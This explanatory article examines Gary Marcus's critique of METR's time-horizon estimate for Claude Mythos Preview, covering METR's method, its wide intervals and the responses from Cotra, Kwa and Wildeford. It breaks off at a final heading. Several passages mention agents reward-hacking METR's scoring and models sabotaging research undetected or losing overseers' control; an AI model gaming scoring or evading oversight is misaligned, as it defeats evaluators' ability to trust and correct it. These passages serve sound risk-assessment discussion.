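# Gary Marcus's "Misplaced Panic" Critique of the Claude Mythos Time-Horizon Graph

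## How METR's graph is made and what it showed for Claude Mythos Preview

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests how much AI systems can do on their own. It is best known for a graph of AI progress that scores each model by roughly how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes about half the time. On 8 May 2026 METR added a score for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic had announced a month before. The score was at least 16 hours, higher than any before it and close to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. Alarm spread on the social network X. Within two days Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had long criticised the industry's claims for large language models such as Mythos, replied with *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. It argued that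 the graph supports much weaker conclusions than people were drawing from it.

Much of that dispute depends on what "16 hours" means, and the phrase is easy to misunderstand without knowing how METR arrives at it.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

The graph plots time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the organisation keeps its current estimates, defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts that an AI agent will succeed at a given rate. Most people quote the 50% horizon, but METR also publishes an 80% horizon. An agent is a model together with its scaffold, the program that lets it run code, use tools and act in steps.

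*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method in March 2025 and applied it to 170 tasks. METR's current suite has 228. Most come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take humans between a minute and 30 hours. A handful come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each. The rest are single steps in a programmer's work that take seconds. Every task is self-contained and has a clear success criterion that a computer can check.

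Kwa and colleagues give examples of tasks that take people from seconds to hours. Picking the one shell script out of four file names takes 3 seconds. Writing a Python script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes when the programmer has to work out the conversion rules from example files. Speeding up a tool that tests trading strategies on past data takes eight hours. The programmer has to write custom code for a graphics processor and keep all the tool's existing features, with the aim of making it 30 times faster.

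METR measures how long a task takes by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do it. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. This calculation excludes failed attempts. For the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in the original paper, Kwa and colleagues collected 558 attempts, of which 286 succeeded.

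Some tasks have no human timing, so METR uses estimates from experts or from the people who checked the task for errors. This affected only 21 tasks in the original suite, but it is more of a concern among the long tasks, which are the ones that matter for Mythos. When METR released the current version of the suite in January 2026, it reported human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Alexander Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, considers the estimates quite noisy. He recalled hearing that, on some tasks with both an estimate and a real timing, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the real one. That figure is second-hand and approximate, but if it is roughly right, a task that METR lists at 16 hours could easily take a professional six hours, or forty.

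METR then runs the agent on each task six times, with limits on time and on tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Each run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at the level of human performance. Staff then look for reward hacks, runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, and rescore them. They also check whether the agent had enough tokens to finish. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

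Each task gets a success rate, and the rates fall as the tasks get longer. METR plots them against the logarithm of human time and fits a logistic curve, a falling S-shape with adjustable position and steepness. The curve starts near 100% for tasks of a few seconds and flattens out towards zero as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve crosses 80%, so it is always shorter, by a factor of four to six in the original paper.

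A model's 50% chance of success at a given task length reflects both which tasks it can do and how reliably it does them. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

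### Why hours measure difficulty

METR (2026) defines a model's time horizon as the amount of serial human labour it can replace with a 50% success rate. Since the unit is hours, many people take the horizon to be the time that a model can work unattended, and METR published a note in January partly to correct this. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, because they look fewer things up and can often write a program in one go. A model that completes a task that takes a person 16 hours may therefore have run for only a few hours.

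The work in a long task must also be serial. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people (or copies of a model) could do them side by side. METR's idea of a long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

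The people METR times are new to each task, like an employee or a freelancer on the first day. Someone who already knew the project would usually need less time. Sixteen hours is therefore about two working days for a capable newcomer on a software job that someone else has already defined.

The graph plots each model's horizon against its release date. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so moving up by a given distance always multiplies the horizon by the same factor. One minute and two minutes are as far apart as eight hours and sixteen hours. If the horizon doubles at regular intervals, the points form a straight line. On an ordinary axis, the same data would look almost flat for years and then turn sharply upwards.

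Kwa and colleagues found a roughly straight line. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes, which is between 11 and 12 doublings. The best-fitting line through all the models had a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months. The graph owes its reputation to this line and the temptation to extend it into the future.

### The result of 8 May 2026

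METR had access to Mythos Preview for a limited period in March 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported that METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. In METR's data, Anthropic's previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6 from February, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

METR computes its intervals by bootstrapping, which estimates how much a result depends on the sample. A program randomly resamples the existing data, drawing first families of related tasks, then tasks within them, then individual runs, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. It then fits the curve again and records the time horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the horizons form the interval. The range of 8.5 to 55 hours shows how much the estimate might have changed if METR had chosen other tasks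 of the same general kind. The low end is one long working day and the high end is nearly seven ordinary ones, and the data are not enough to determine where in that range the model belongs.

METR uses "at least" because it declines to give an exact number above 16 hours. The figure is not a guaranteed minimum, since the interval extends well below it.

METR's intervals were already wide before Mythos. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and it stressed in a January note that it meant those error bars seriously. The intervals are wide mainly because there are too few long tasks. The curve comes down only where the model fails, and a strong model fails mostly on the longest tasks. If a random redraw of the tasks leaves out a few of those, the 50% point moves far to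 the right. Raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 helped reduce the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

Kwa and colleagues point out that errors in the horizon estimates are highly correlated between models, because a task suite that is too easy raises every model's horizon at once. They therefore trust the slope of the long-run trend more than any single model's horizon. By the same reasoning, a comparison between two models on the same tasks is more reliable than either model's figure in hours, at least while both are in the range that the tasks cover well.

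Mythos was at the edge of that range. Only 5 of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, and the longest is 30 hours. METR described the result as "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks" and called measurements in this region unstable. Its page now warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. According to The Decoder, METR thinks the suite could still be used to distinguish a much more capable model from the best publicly known ones, but that figures in this region are too unreliable for precise comparisons or extrapolation. The limit comes from the tasks and would apply to any model of similar strength.

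In January, METR had already noted that the new suite contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do, and said that it was working on longer ones. These are slow to produce. A commenter on the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* estimates that the existing human timings for HCAST and RE-Bench, which are incomplete, took several researcher-years. The commenter expects the difficulty of building and timing tasks to grow exponentially with their length, and adds that most work of 16 hours or more is not fully self-contained.

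The 80% horizon is more reliable. METR's data put it at 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos, compared with a previous best of about an hour and a half. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also records the Mythos figure. The suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than three hours, so the shortage of very long tasks affects this estimate much less. Before the result came out, the statistical consultant abstatisticalconsulting expected, in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, that METR might be unable to measure the 50% horizon accurately but would still be able to measure the 80% horizon. The three-hour figure is probably more usable than the sixteen-hour one, though it estimates the task length at which Mythos succeeds 80% of the time rather than 50%.

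### Which Mythos METR tested

METR lists the model as "Claude Mythos Preview (early)" because its March tests used a checkpoint, a copy saved during training, that predates the version Anthropic announced on 7 April. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the announcement, described Mythos Preview as the company's most capable model so far and reported a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. Anthropic gave the model to the participants in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing weaknesses in important software.

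The two versions seem to differ a good deal. Barry says METR's time-horizon result is one of several based on the early checkpoint, which he describes as notably less capable than the April release. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an earlier and a newer checkpoint and got stronger results from the newer one, including the first completion of both of its simulated network attacks. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI collected about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found the early version very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the April version about seven months ahead of the trend.

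All the detailed evidence for this gap concerns cybersecurity, which is only one part of METR's suite, so it can't be used directly to correct the time horizon. Before METR published, abstatisticalconsulting used an index that Anthropic computes from many benchmarks to predict that Mythos Preview would have a 50% horizon of 40.3 hours and an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours. METR measured an 80% horizon of a little over three hours for the early checkpoint. The shortfall is a rough hint that the checkpoint was weaker, but it could also be ordinary error in a prediction based on a small number of earlier models. Either way, the point on the graph more likely understates than overstates the model that Anthropic announced, and METR's interval does not account for the difference.

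### The reaction on X

The graph circulated on X with few of these qualifications. People saw a line that had been climbing for years and a new point at the top, in a zone that METR had marked as beyond reliable measurement. Marcus wrote that "the Twitterverse quickly became overwhelmed with panic", and he opened his essay with a selection of the posts.

One of the people Marcus names is Peter Wildeford, a forecaster he considers usually sober. Wildeford worried that Mythos had "broken" the graph, meaning that METR could no longer measure the limits of what AI can do. An account named Lisan al-Ghaib jokingly extended the trend until "time horizons will be 580 times the age of the universe". At one doubling every seven months, a 16-hour time horizon would reach that length in only about 30 years, after about 52 doublings.

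## What Marcus argued

Marcus is a professor emeritus at New York University, a best-selling author and the founder of a machine-learning company that Uber bought. He has long argued that scaling, or training ever larger neural networks on ever more data, will not by itself lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as flexible as a person. He repeated this argument in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025).

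Marcus concedes several points before he objects. He thinks METR's graph has a number of problems, but assumes for the sake of argument that METR made it carefully. He calls Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, "a real advance" and supposes that Mythos builds on some of what Anthropic learned from it. He considers Mythos very good at coding compared with earlier models. He had already praised Claude Code in an April newsletter titled *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (large language model).

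### The claims in order

Marcus first points out that the 16-hour figure is for tasks the model completes half the time. He considers that a low bar because he sees unreliability as the main problem with generative AI. He notes that METR's 80% graph has the same general shape but much lower values. If people demanded 80% or 95% success, the existing tasks would still be hard enough to measure progress, so he dismisses Wildeford's worry about a "broken" graph as a red herring. He knows of no data for 95% or 99% success and sees no basis for assuming those curves will keep rising. He adds that a task of a day or two is short compared with the work of a software engineer, who may oversee a project for months or years.

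Marcus also argues that the graph covers only software. A 16-hour horizon on software tasks does not mean that Mythos can do most of what a person can do in 16 hours, such as watching a new film and discussing its plot. He expects the techniques behind Mythos to work best in coding and mathematics, where a program can check whether an answer is right.

The graph also doesn't show what caused the gains. Marcus suspects that much of the recent improvement comes from symbolic tools (conventional software that follows explicit rules) and from the harness around the model. He takes this as support for neurosymbolic AI, which combines such software with neural networks. If he is right, the graph gives investors poor evidence that spending another trillion dollars on larger models will continue the trend.

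Marcus then cites a chart from the technology writer Ramez Naam to argue that Mythos is not far off the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. This responds to claims of a sudden leap but does little to reassure people who were already worried about the trend.

Marcus's last objection is to the extrapolation. He uses the term "trillion pound baby fallacy" for the assumption that whatever has doubled will keep doubling, as if a baby's early growth would continue until college. He lists several things that might slow AI down. Energy or chips could run short, and tuning models to benchmarks may only get developers so far. Formal checking may not work on less formal problems. Current methods may never fix some weaknesses, such as hallucination, the confident invention of false information.

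Near the end, Marcus says his "strong intuition" is that Mythos will score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a test of real freelance projects. He also expects no meaningful improvement on physical jobs, so he thinks the number of jobs that AI can take over entirely should stay small, "at least for now". He concludes that "there is no need (yet?) to panic". The "(yet?)" limits this judgement to May 2026 and leaves open whether a later model might justify alarm.

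Marcus cites the 16-hour figure without mentioning METR's wide interval or its warning about measurements in this range, both of which would have helped his argument. He also does not mention that METR tested an early checkpoint, which would have counted against it.

### Which claims depend on which

The essay mixes statements about what the graph measures, objections to what people infer from it, and forecasts. They need different kinds of evidence.

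| Marcus's claim | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The headline figure is for 50% success on software tasks, and the graph does not show what caused the gains | Description | A misreading of METR's method |
| A long 50% horizon does not imply reliable work | Objection to an inference | High success rates on equally long tasks |
| Skill at software does not imply skill at most work | Objection to an inference | Similar gains in unrelated fields |
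| The gains do not prove that scaling alone works | Objection to an inference | Similar gains from larger models with the same tools |
| One high point does not make Mythos a leap | Objection to an inference | A jump above trend on broader measures |
| Past doublings do not imply endless ones | Objection to an inference | A good reason to expect no limits |
| Mythos will score under 20% on the RLI | Forecast | A score of 20% or more |
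| AI will be able to replace few whole jobs for now | Forecast | Employers handing over whole jobs on a large scale |

Hardly anyone disputes the descriptions. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors complained in METR's January note that many people overstate how precise the measurements are and draw conclusions the evidence does not fully support.

Marcus's objections are mostly independent of one another. If researchers found that Mythos owed nearly all its gains to the neural network, he would lose his argument for neurosymbolic AI, but the graph would still cover only software and the headline figure would still be for 50% success. If Mythos turned out to complete 16-hour software tasks nine times in ten, his complaint about reliability would fail, at least for such tasks, but the result wouldn't show how well Mythos does legal work or nursing. Two of his claims are connected, because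 he expects the gains to be largest in coding and mathematics partly because he thinks tools for checking answers produced them. If those tools contributed little, he would need another reason to expect the gains to stay in those fields.

His RLI forecast is the easiest claim to test. A score of 30% would prove it wrong and make generalizing from software to other work seem less rash, though METR's graph would still not have been evidence for doing so. If the score were 8%, the forecast would be right, but the questions about tools and doubling times would remain open.

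Marcus's claim that the doublings must end is hard to disprove because he gives no date. On 20 November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The title alone shows that the doublings had not ended within six months, though Marcus never said they would. His forecast rules out only endless growth, so it is little help in predicting the next two years.

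Marcus's conclusion that there is "no need to panic" depends most on his forecasts of a low score on freelance work and few replaceable jobs. Either would be a reason for calm, though he offers the first as an intuition. His descriptions and objections are the hardest parts of the essay to dispute, but they support the conclusion least. A reader could accept all of them and still be alarmed for reasons other than the graph.

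### The 2025 critique of the same graph

The problems that Marcus set aside in 2026 come from *The latest AI scaling graph*, an essay he wrote in early May 2025 with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. They replied to the first version of the graph and to METR's addition of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini that April.

Marcus and Davis praise much of METR's work, calling some of it "terrific". They admire the care that went into the problems and think the technical paper is mostly responsible in describing its limits. One task they single out is to write a program that processes payments from different time zones and currencies without recording any twice. The specification is 3,000 words long, and human experts take an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes to complete the task. Marcus and Davis are angry at METR's blog and tweets, which they think dropped the paper's qualifications,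 and at the people who went further. When one tweet predicted that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks that take over an hour, they replied that AI could not yet be trusted to find the r's in "strawberry".

Marcus and Davis object mainly to the vertical axis, which they consider arbitrary. The time a person needs for a task depends on many things that have little to do with what is hard for a model. For example, counting words takes longer when the passage is longer, or when the alphabet has unfamiliar rules for where words end. On METR's graph, GPT-4 had a horizon of four minutes. Marcus and Davis think one could assemble a reasonable set of word-counting and question-answering tasks that take people 30 seconds on average, and another set that takes them 20 minutes, and find that GPT-4 gets half of each right. The four-minute figure would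 then depend partly on METR's choice of problems.

They are right about that, but they also say that an axis like this cannot support predictions at all, which is a much bigger claim. If a different set of tasks made every model's horizon five times as long, all the points would move up by the same distance, and the slope, which Kwa and colleagues trust more than any single horizon, would stay the same. The objection affects the trend only if changing the tasks would help new models more than old ones, or the reverse. Marcus and Davis do suggest how that could happen. They think developers had probably been creating a lot of extra training data aimed at software benchmarks, which would raise the newer models' scores on software more than on other work.

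Marcus and Davis's best-known example is songwriting. Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for five years. They ask whether METR should average their times, or give Dylan's more weight because he wrote more songs. The example is a good argument against putting all human activity on one axis, but a weaker one against the graph itself, because METR's tasks have a fixed specification and a test for success, and songs have neither.

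They also objected that the graph does not show which tasks a model can do reliably, or when it will be able to do a given task. Because METR had looked only at software, they thought the trend might not apply elsewhere. A commenter on the AI news site Transformer later recalled Marcus as having expected the trend not to apply to other kinds of work, and judged that he was probably wrong, citing METR's July 2025 study of other domains. Marcus and Davis had been more cautious than that. They wrote that results elsewhere "might be quite different" and that nobody on social media had considered the possibility.

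The 2026 essay is easier to defend because Marcus stopped relying on the complaint about the axis. Someone who thinks METR's hours are a good measure of software difficulty can still agree with him about reliability, other kinds of work and extrapolation.

### The April post and the "wall" essay

Marcus had already told people not to panic about Mythos. The day after Anthropic's announcement, he published *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, subtitled "No need to panic just yet". That piece was about cybersecurity. Anthropic had said that Mythos found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman had written about his worry over what would happen if everyone had such a tool.

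Marcus's first reason was that the test was easier than real life because sandboxing was off. A sandbox keeps a program, such as the code on a web page, away from the rest of the computer. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the writer Cal Newport traces this point to a remark by Philo Groves about the attack on the Firefox browser. That attack also built on flaws that Anthropic's earlier model Opus had found. Marcus's point is fair and limits what the demonstration proved.

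Marcus's second reason was that open-weight models, which anyone can download, could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did "in a simplified preparation". According to a reader's comment under Newport's article, the evidence came from the security company Aisle, which had given the small models the faulty piece of code directly, often with hints. Recognising a flaw in a single function is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system. The reader quotes Aisle's own caution that this performance is an upper limit on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. Aisle adds that a good scaffold can narrow the search in the same way, but the reader points out that Aisle did not reproduce that step.

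Marcus's third reason was that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models. This claim has not held up well for cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's later comparison put the April version well ahead of the trend, though not the early version on METR's graph. Marcus wrote "we were played", but he also took the demonstration as proof that regulation and technical defences needed work.

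In May, Marcus brought up his 2022 essay for the magazine Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, in response to Wildeford. He remarked in brackets that the essay was about the limits of pure scaling, not what Wildeford was discussing. He also told Communications of the ACM that it was about why scaling would not lead to AGI.

The text mostly supports him. Marcus argued there that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, works best when rough results are good enough and mistakes do little harm. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2020 that language models improved steadily with more data. Marcus replied that predicting the next word is not the same as understanding, and that such "scaling laws" were observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law about computer chips arguably had. He wanted hybrid systems that also manipulate symbols. His main example was a 2021 contest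 to play the dungeon game NetHack, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one. Marcus repeated much of this in the 2026 essay, including the emphasis on reliability, the distrust of extrapolation and the case for symbolic tools.

Still, Marcus is partly responsible for the misreading. He wrote in the title that deep learning, not scaling, is hitting a wall, and he suggested in the text that the field might "already" be approaching diminishing returns. People who remember the essay as a prediction that progress would soon slow have some basis for doing so.

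### What he is denying

Marcus argues that METR's graph does not show that general intelligence is imminent. In the May essay, he says that AI is definitely getting better at some things but that there is no reason to think it is close to fully general. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make the same case more broadly in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, arguing that people who announce AGI mistake high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, for flexibility in the real world.

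He kept to this position as the results became more impressive. When OpenAI released a large set of new mathematics in October 2026, he wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the system "could be a legitimate step toward AGI", or could be a clever use of synthetic data and the proof checker Lean, with no value outside mathematics. He complained that OpenAI had disclosed too little about its method and failure rate for anyone to tell which. In November, news came that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called it "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived, because Alpöge had guided the work for months.

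This makes his view hard to refute, because he can accept almost any achievement in a single field and reply that it is not general. The RLI forecast is therefore valuable, since it commits him to a number on a test outside coding and mathematics. He has moved less on reliability. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), a November post mainly about the finances of AI companies, he still lists unreliability among the technology's failings, though he allows that some future AI may do better. The mistake he admits there is underestimating how long investors would stay enthusiastic.

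In the May essay, Marcus assumes that people were panicking about general intelligence and lost jobs. But a model that is good only at software could still be dangerous if it helps attackers break into networks or speeds up the building of its successors. Pointing out that the graph covers only software does not ease those worries, and Marcus does not address them in the essay.

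## The case for concern, and METR's own reading

Few people answered Marcus directly, apart from some readers in the comments under his essay, most of whom agreed with him. The best arguments against his view come from people who were not replying to the essay. Peter Wildeford's post preceded it and helped provoke it, though the post did play on the title of Marcus's 2022 piece about deep learning hitting a wall. Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* appeared in March 2026, and Thomas Kwa's note for METR in January. Cotra and Kwa both work at METR and wrote before it had published a result for Mythos.

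Marcus's word "panic" fits only part of the reaction to the graph. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, a newsletter that favours rapid economic growth, called the weekend's argument a "classic" X brouhaha and mentioned an enthusiastic poster who thought AI was "taking off". Wildeford was worried, but his worry was narrower than a fear that general intelligence had arrived.

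### Why a missing upper limit matters

Wildeford argued that the limit is now our ability to measure AI capabilities. Timothy B. Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) explains that METR needs a mix of tasks, some that a model can solve and harder ones that it can't. The successes set a lower bound on the model's ability, and the failures set an upper bound. When a model solves most of the hardest tasks, METR still has the lower bound but loses the upper one.

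This had begun before Mythos. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in February, and METR's interval for its time horizon ran from about 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR urged people at the time to take its warnings about noise literally. The top of that range is higher than the 55 hours METR later gave for Mythos, but that doesn't mean Opus 4.6 was the better model. Both numbers are far above 30 hours, the length of the longest task in the suite. METR got them by extending its fitted curve past that task, without having seen any model fail at a task that long.

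The loss matters because people who assess risk need to know what a model can't do. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan for regular public assessments of whether AI companies pose a significant near-term risk of losing control of their systems. METR planned to base these at first on tests of the most advanced models, along with real-world incidents, extrapolation and information from the companies. The simplest argument an assessor can make for low risk is that a model is too weak to do serious harm even if it tries. If sabotaging a company's research without getting caught would take a skilled person two weeks, and the best model fails at nearly everything longer than an afternoon, the assessor can be fairly confident that the model couldn't do it, whatever its intentions. Without an upper limit on the model's abilities, the assessor has to show that safeguards would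 stop the model or that it wouldn't try, and both are harder to test.

Marcus answers Wildeford that METR could demand a higher success rate. That works for measuring progress, but it doesn't restore the upper limit that a risk assessment needs. Even if we know that a model reliably completes three-hour tasks, we know little about the longest task it might complete once. An attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked, and who loses little when one fails, can keep trying. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is about 89%. This overstates the danger, because real attempts are not fully independent, since a model fails some tasks on every run. Still, the risk depends on occasional successes, which a stricter pass rate hides.

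Wildeford's observation is also limited, because METR's failure to find a ceiling is not evidence that the ceiling is high. Mythos might have a true 50% horizon of nine hours, which the interval allows. By METR's account in The Decoder, the suite could still pick out a much stronger model, so an enormous jump would probably have shown up, but METR could no longer rule out a moderately large one.

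Writing longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but it is slow. METR and Epoch AI built a set of long programming tasks called MirrorCode, but models solved part of it while it was still in development. The set was also less like METR's existing tasks than they had hoped. Kinniment and colleagues named the problem in the title of METR's November update, which includes the words "are getting harder to measure" after a mention of rapid improvement.

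### Why being on trend is little comfort

Marcus's point that Mythos was close to trend on a broader index is no comfort to someone who was already worried about where the trend leads.

If one takes 16 hours at face value, a time horizon that doubles every seven months would reach about 52 hours in a year, more than a working week. Doubling every four months, the pace that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives for METR's graph, would bring it to 128 hours, more than three working weeks. METR warned against precise extrapolation from this point, and starting from 8.5 hours would roughly halve both results. Even then, the faster pace would bring it to more than one and a half working weeks within a year.

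The claim that Mythos is on trend is reassuring only to people who also believe the trend will soon slow. Marcus believes that growth has to slow at some point, and he is surely right about the very long run. But growth can still double a few times before it stops, and two more years of this trend would be enough to justify most of the concern.

### How Cotra changed her forecast

Cotra's post is useful because she had recorded her expectations before she had to decide how far to trust a noisy result. On 14 January she forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest, at about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Because there were signs that progress had sped up, she set her median at 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about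 40.

A few weeks later METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The best measured horizon was already halfway to Cotra's forecast for the whole year. She did not take the 12 hours literally, because she knew that the confidence interval was wide and that METR had guessed the length of many long tasks instead of timing people on them.

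Instead she looked at the tasks. The suite had 19 software tasks with an estimated length of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. She also considered projects outside the suite, in which agents had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions) and had moved a large game to a new platform. These would have taken people weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than most people had expected. With ten months of the year left, she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks in December. She now guessed that their time horizon would be over 100 hours on tasks like METR's, if anyone could still measure it.

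The first half of this update is better supported than the second. If the true figure in February was anywhere near 12 hours, a single doubling would reach 24, and even the slow historical trend allows more than one doubling in ten months. Getting from 12 hours to 100 in that time takes about three doublings, or one every three and a quarter months. For that to happen, either the recent burst of progress must continue or Opus 4.6 must already have been well above 12 hours. Cotra had reasons to believe something like this, but the evidence for the burst is a comparison of a few noisy measurements.

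Her counts can also support either concern or Marcus's skepticism. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 long tasks at least once, which matters to someone worried about the upper limit of what it can do. Marcus could reply that it was reliable on just four.

Cotra also doubted that time horizons mean much beyond a few weeks of work. Several people can't sensibly split up the debugging of one failed test, because each step depends on the last. But in a month-long project to build an online shop, one person can build the checkout page while another builds the stock list. She suspects that many long software projects are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. In the extreme case, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents assigning the pieces to others.

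Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work. People on a large project benefit from an unwritten, shared understanding of the whole, and dividing a six-month project into parts that don't depend on that understanding might take two months. But agents are cheap enough to run, and persistent enough, to keep far more detailed records than human teams do, so she thinks it might work for a surprising number of projects. Marcus remarks that software engineers oversee projects for months or years, but if Cotra is even partly right, a model wouldn't need a horizon of years to take on much of that work.

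### What Kwa says people get wrong

METR's January note takes a position between the two camps. Kwa, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors, wrote it because he kept seeing people misread the work, and he accepts much of what Marcus would say four months later.

He said he had "no idea" whether Opus 4.5's true time horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and he sees little point in caring whether a new model's horizon is 10% or 20% longer than the last one's. Reasonable choices about how to time people also change the numbers. For example, if METR had averaged successful times in the ordinary way, average task times would have been about 25% longer.

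Kwa also warns against treating the tasks as a fair sample of work. METR mostly builds tasks that models can't yet do but might manage in a year or two, which could favour the kinds of task on which models are about to improve. If a computer can grade a task, AI companies can also train models on similar ones. To avoid overestimating what models do in real work, METR would have to build tasks more realistic than those the companies use for training, which Kwa considers hard. Marcus's complaint about developers teaching to the test is much the same. Kwa adds that horizons differ enormously between fields. He still can't explain why OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a job and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance software jobs, even though a higher price should usually mean more hours of work.

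The misreading that matters most in practice is that people can hand over any task shorter than a model's horizon. Some jobs are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially when mistakes are serious and hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work AI takes over, because a better model might need help half as often but fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix. Measuring how much a model speeds up research would require recording how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the results and doing the rest by hand.

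Kwa is also wary of talk about horizons of months or years. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most human projects of that length involve other people. A "three-year horizon" could mean that a model can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. None of METR's tasks involves a conversation with a person, so they can't show which meaning is right.

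Kwa still sees a good argument that the horizon will eventually grow faster than exponentially. An AI that could do everything people can do would have no task length at which it began to fail, so its horizon would be infinite, and doubling at a fixed rate never reaches infinity. If AGI is possible, this argument implies that the line will bend upwards, rather than downwards as Marcus expects. Kwa gives no date for the bend, and he notes that changing the assumption about it in one forecasting model moves the predicted arrival of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

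### What Kwa still defends

Kwa lists these misreadings but still defends the slope. He thinks the most important numbers in the paper are the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the date, in 2030, when a straight extrapolation reaches one month of work (167 working hours).

His reason is that the models on the graph differ so much that fairly large errors hardly change the line. He gives the example of GPT-2, whose horizon might be half a second or three seconds, a sixfold difference. Yet a line from GPT-2 to OpenAI's o3, about six years later, gives a doubling time of roughly five and a half months with the first figure and six and a half with the second. An error of the same size in a single recent model's horizon would make that model look either ordinary or astonishing.

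Later work supports him. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis in November and allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but individual horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people could multiply or divide them by 2.3.

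Neither analysis rules out the possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. Kwa relays a related worry from his colleague Tom Cunningham: since METR has not timed people on most of the longer tasks, a consistent error in its estimates could distort how much progress sped up in 2025. The slope over six years is therefore better supported than any claim about the latest year, including Cotra's.

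Kwa's position gives little support to either side's reading of the Mythos point. People who saw a dramatic jump relied on the kind of number he trusts least. But his defence of the slope counts against Marcus and Davis's 2025 complaint about the axis, at least for software and research tasks.

### How the concern changed by November

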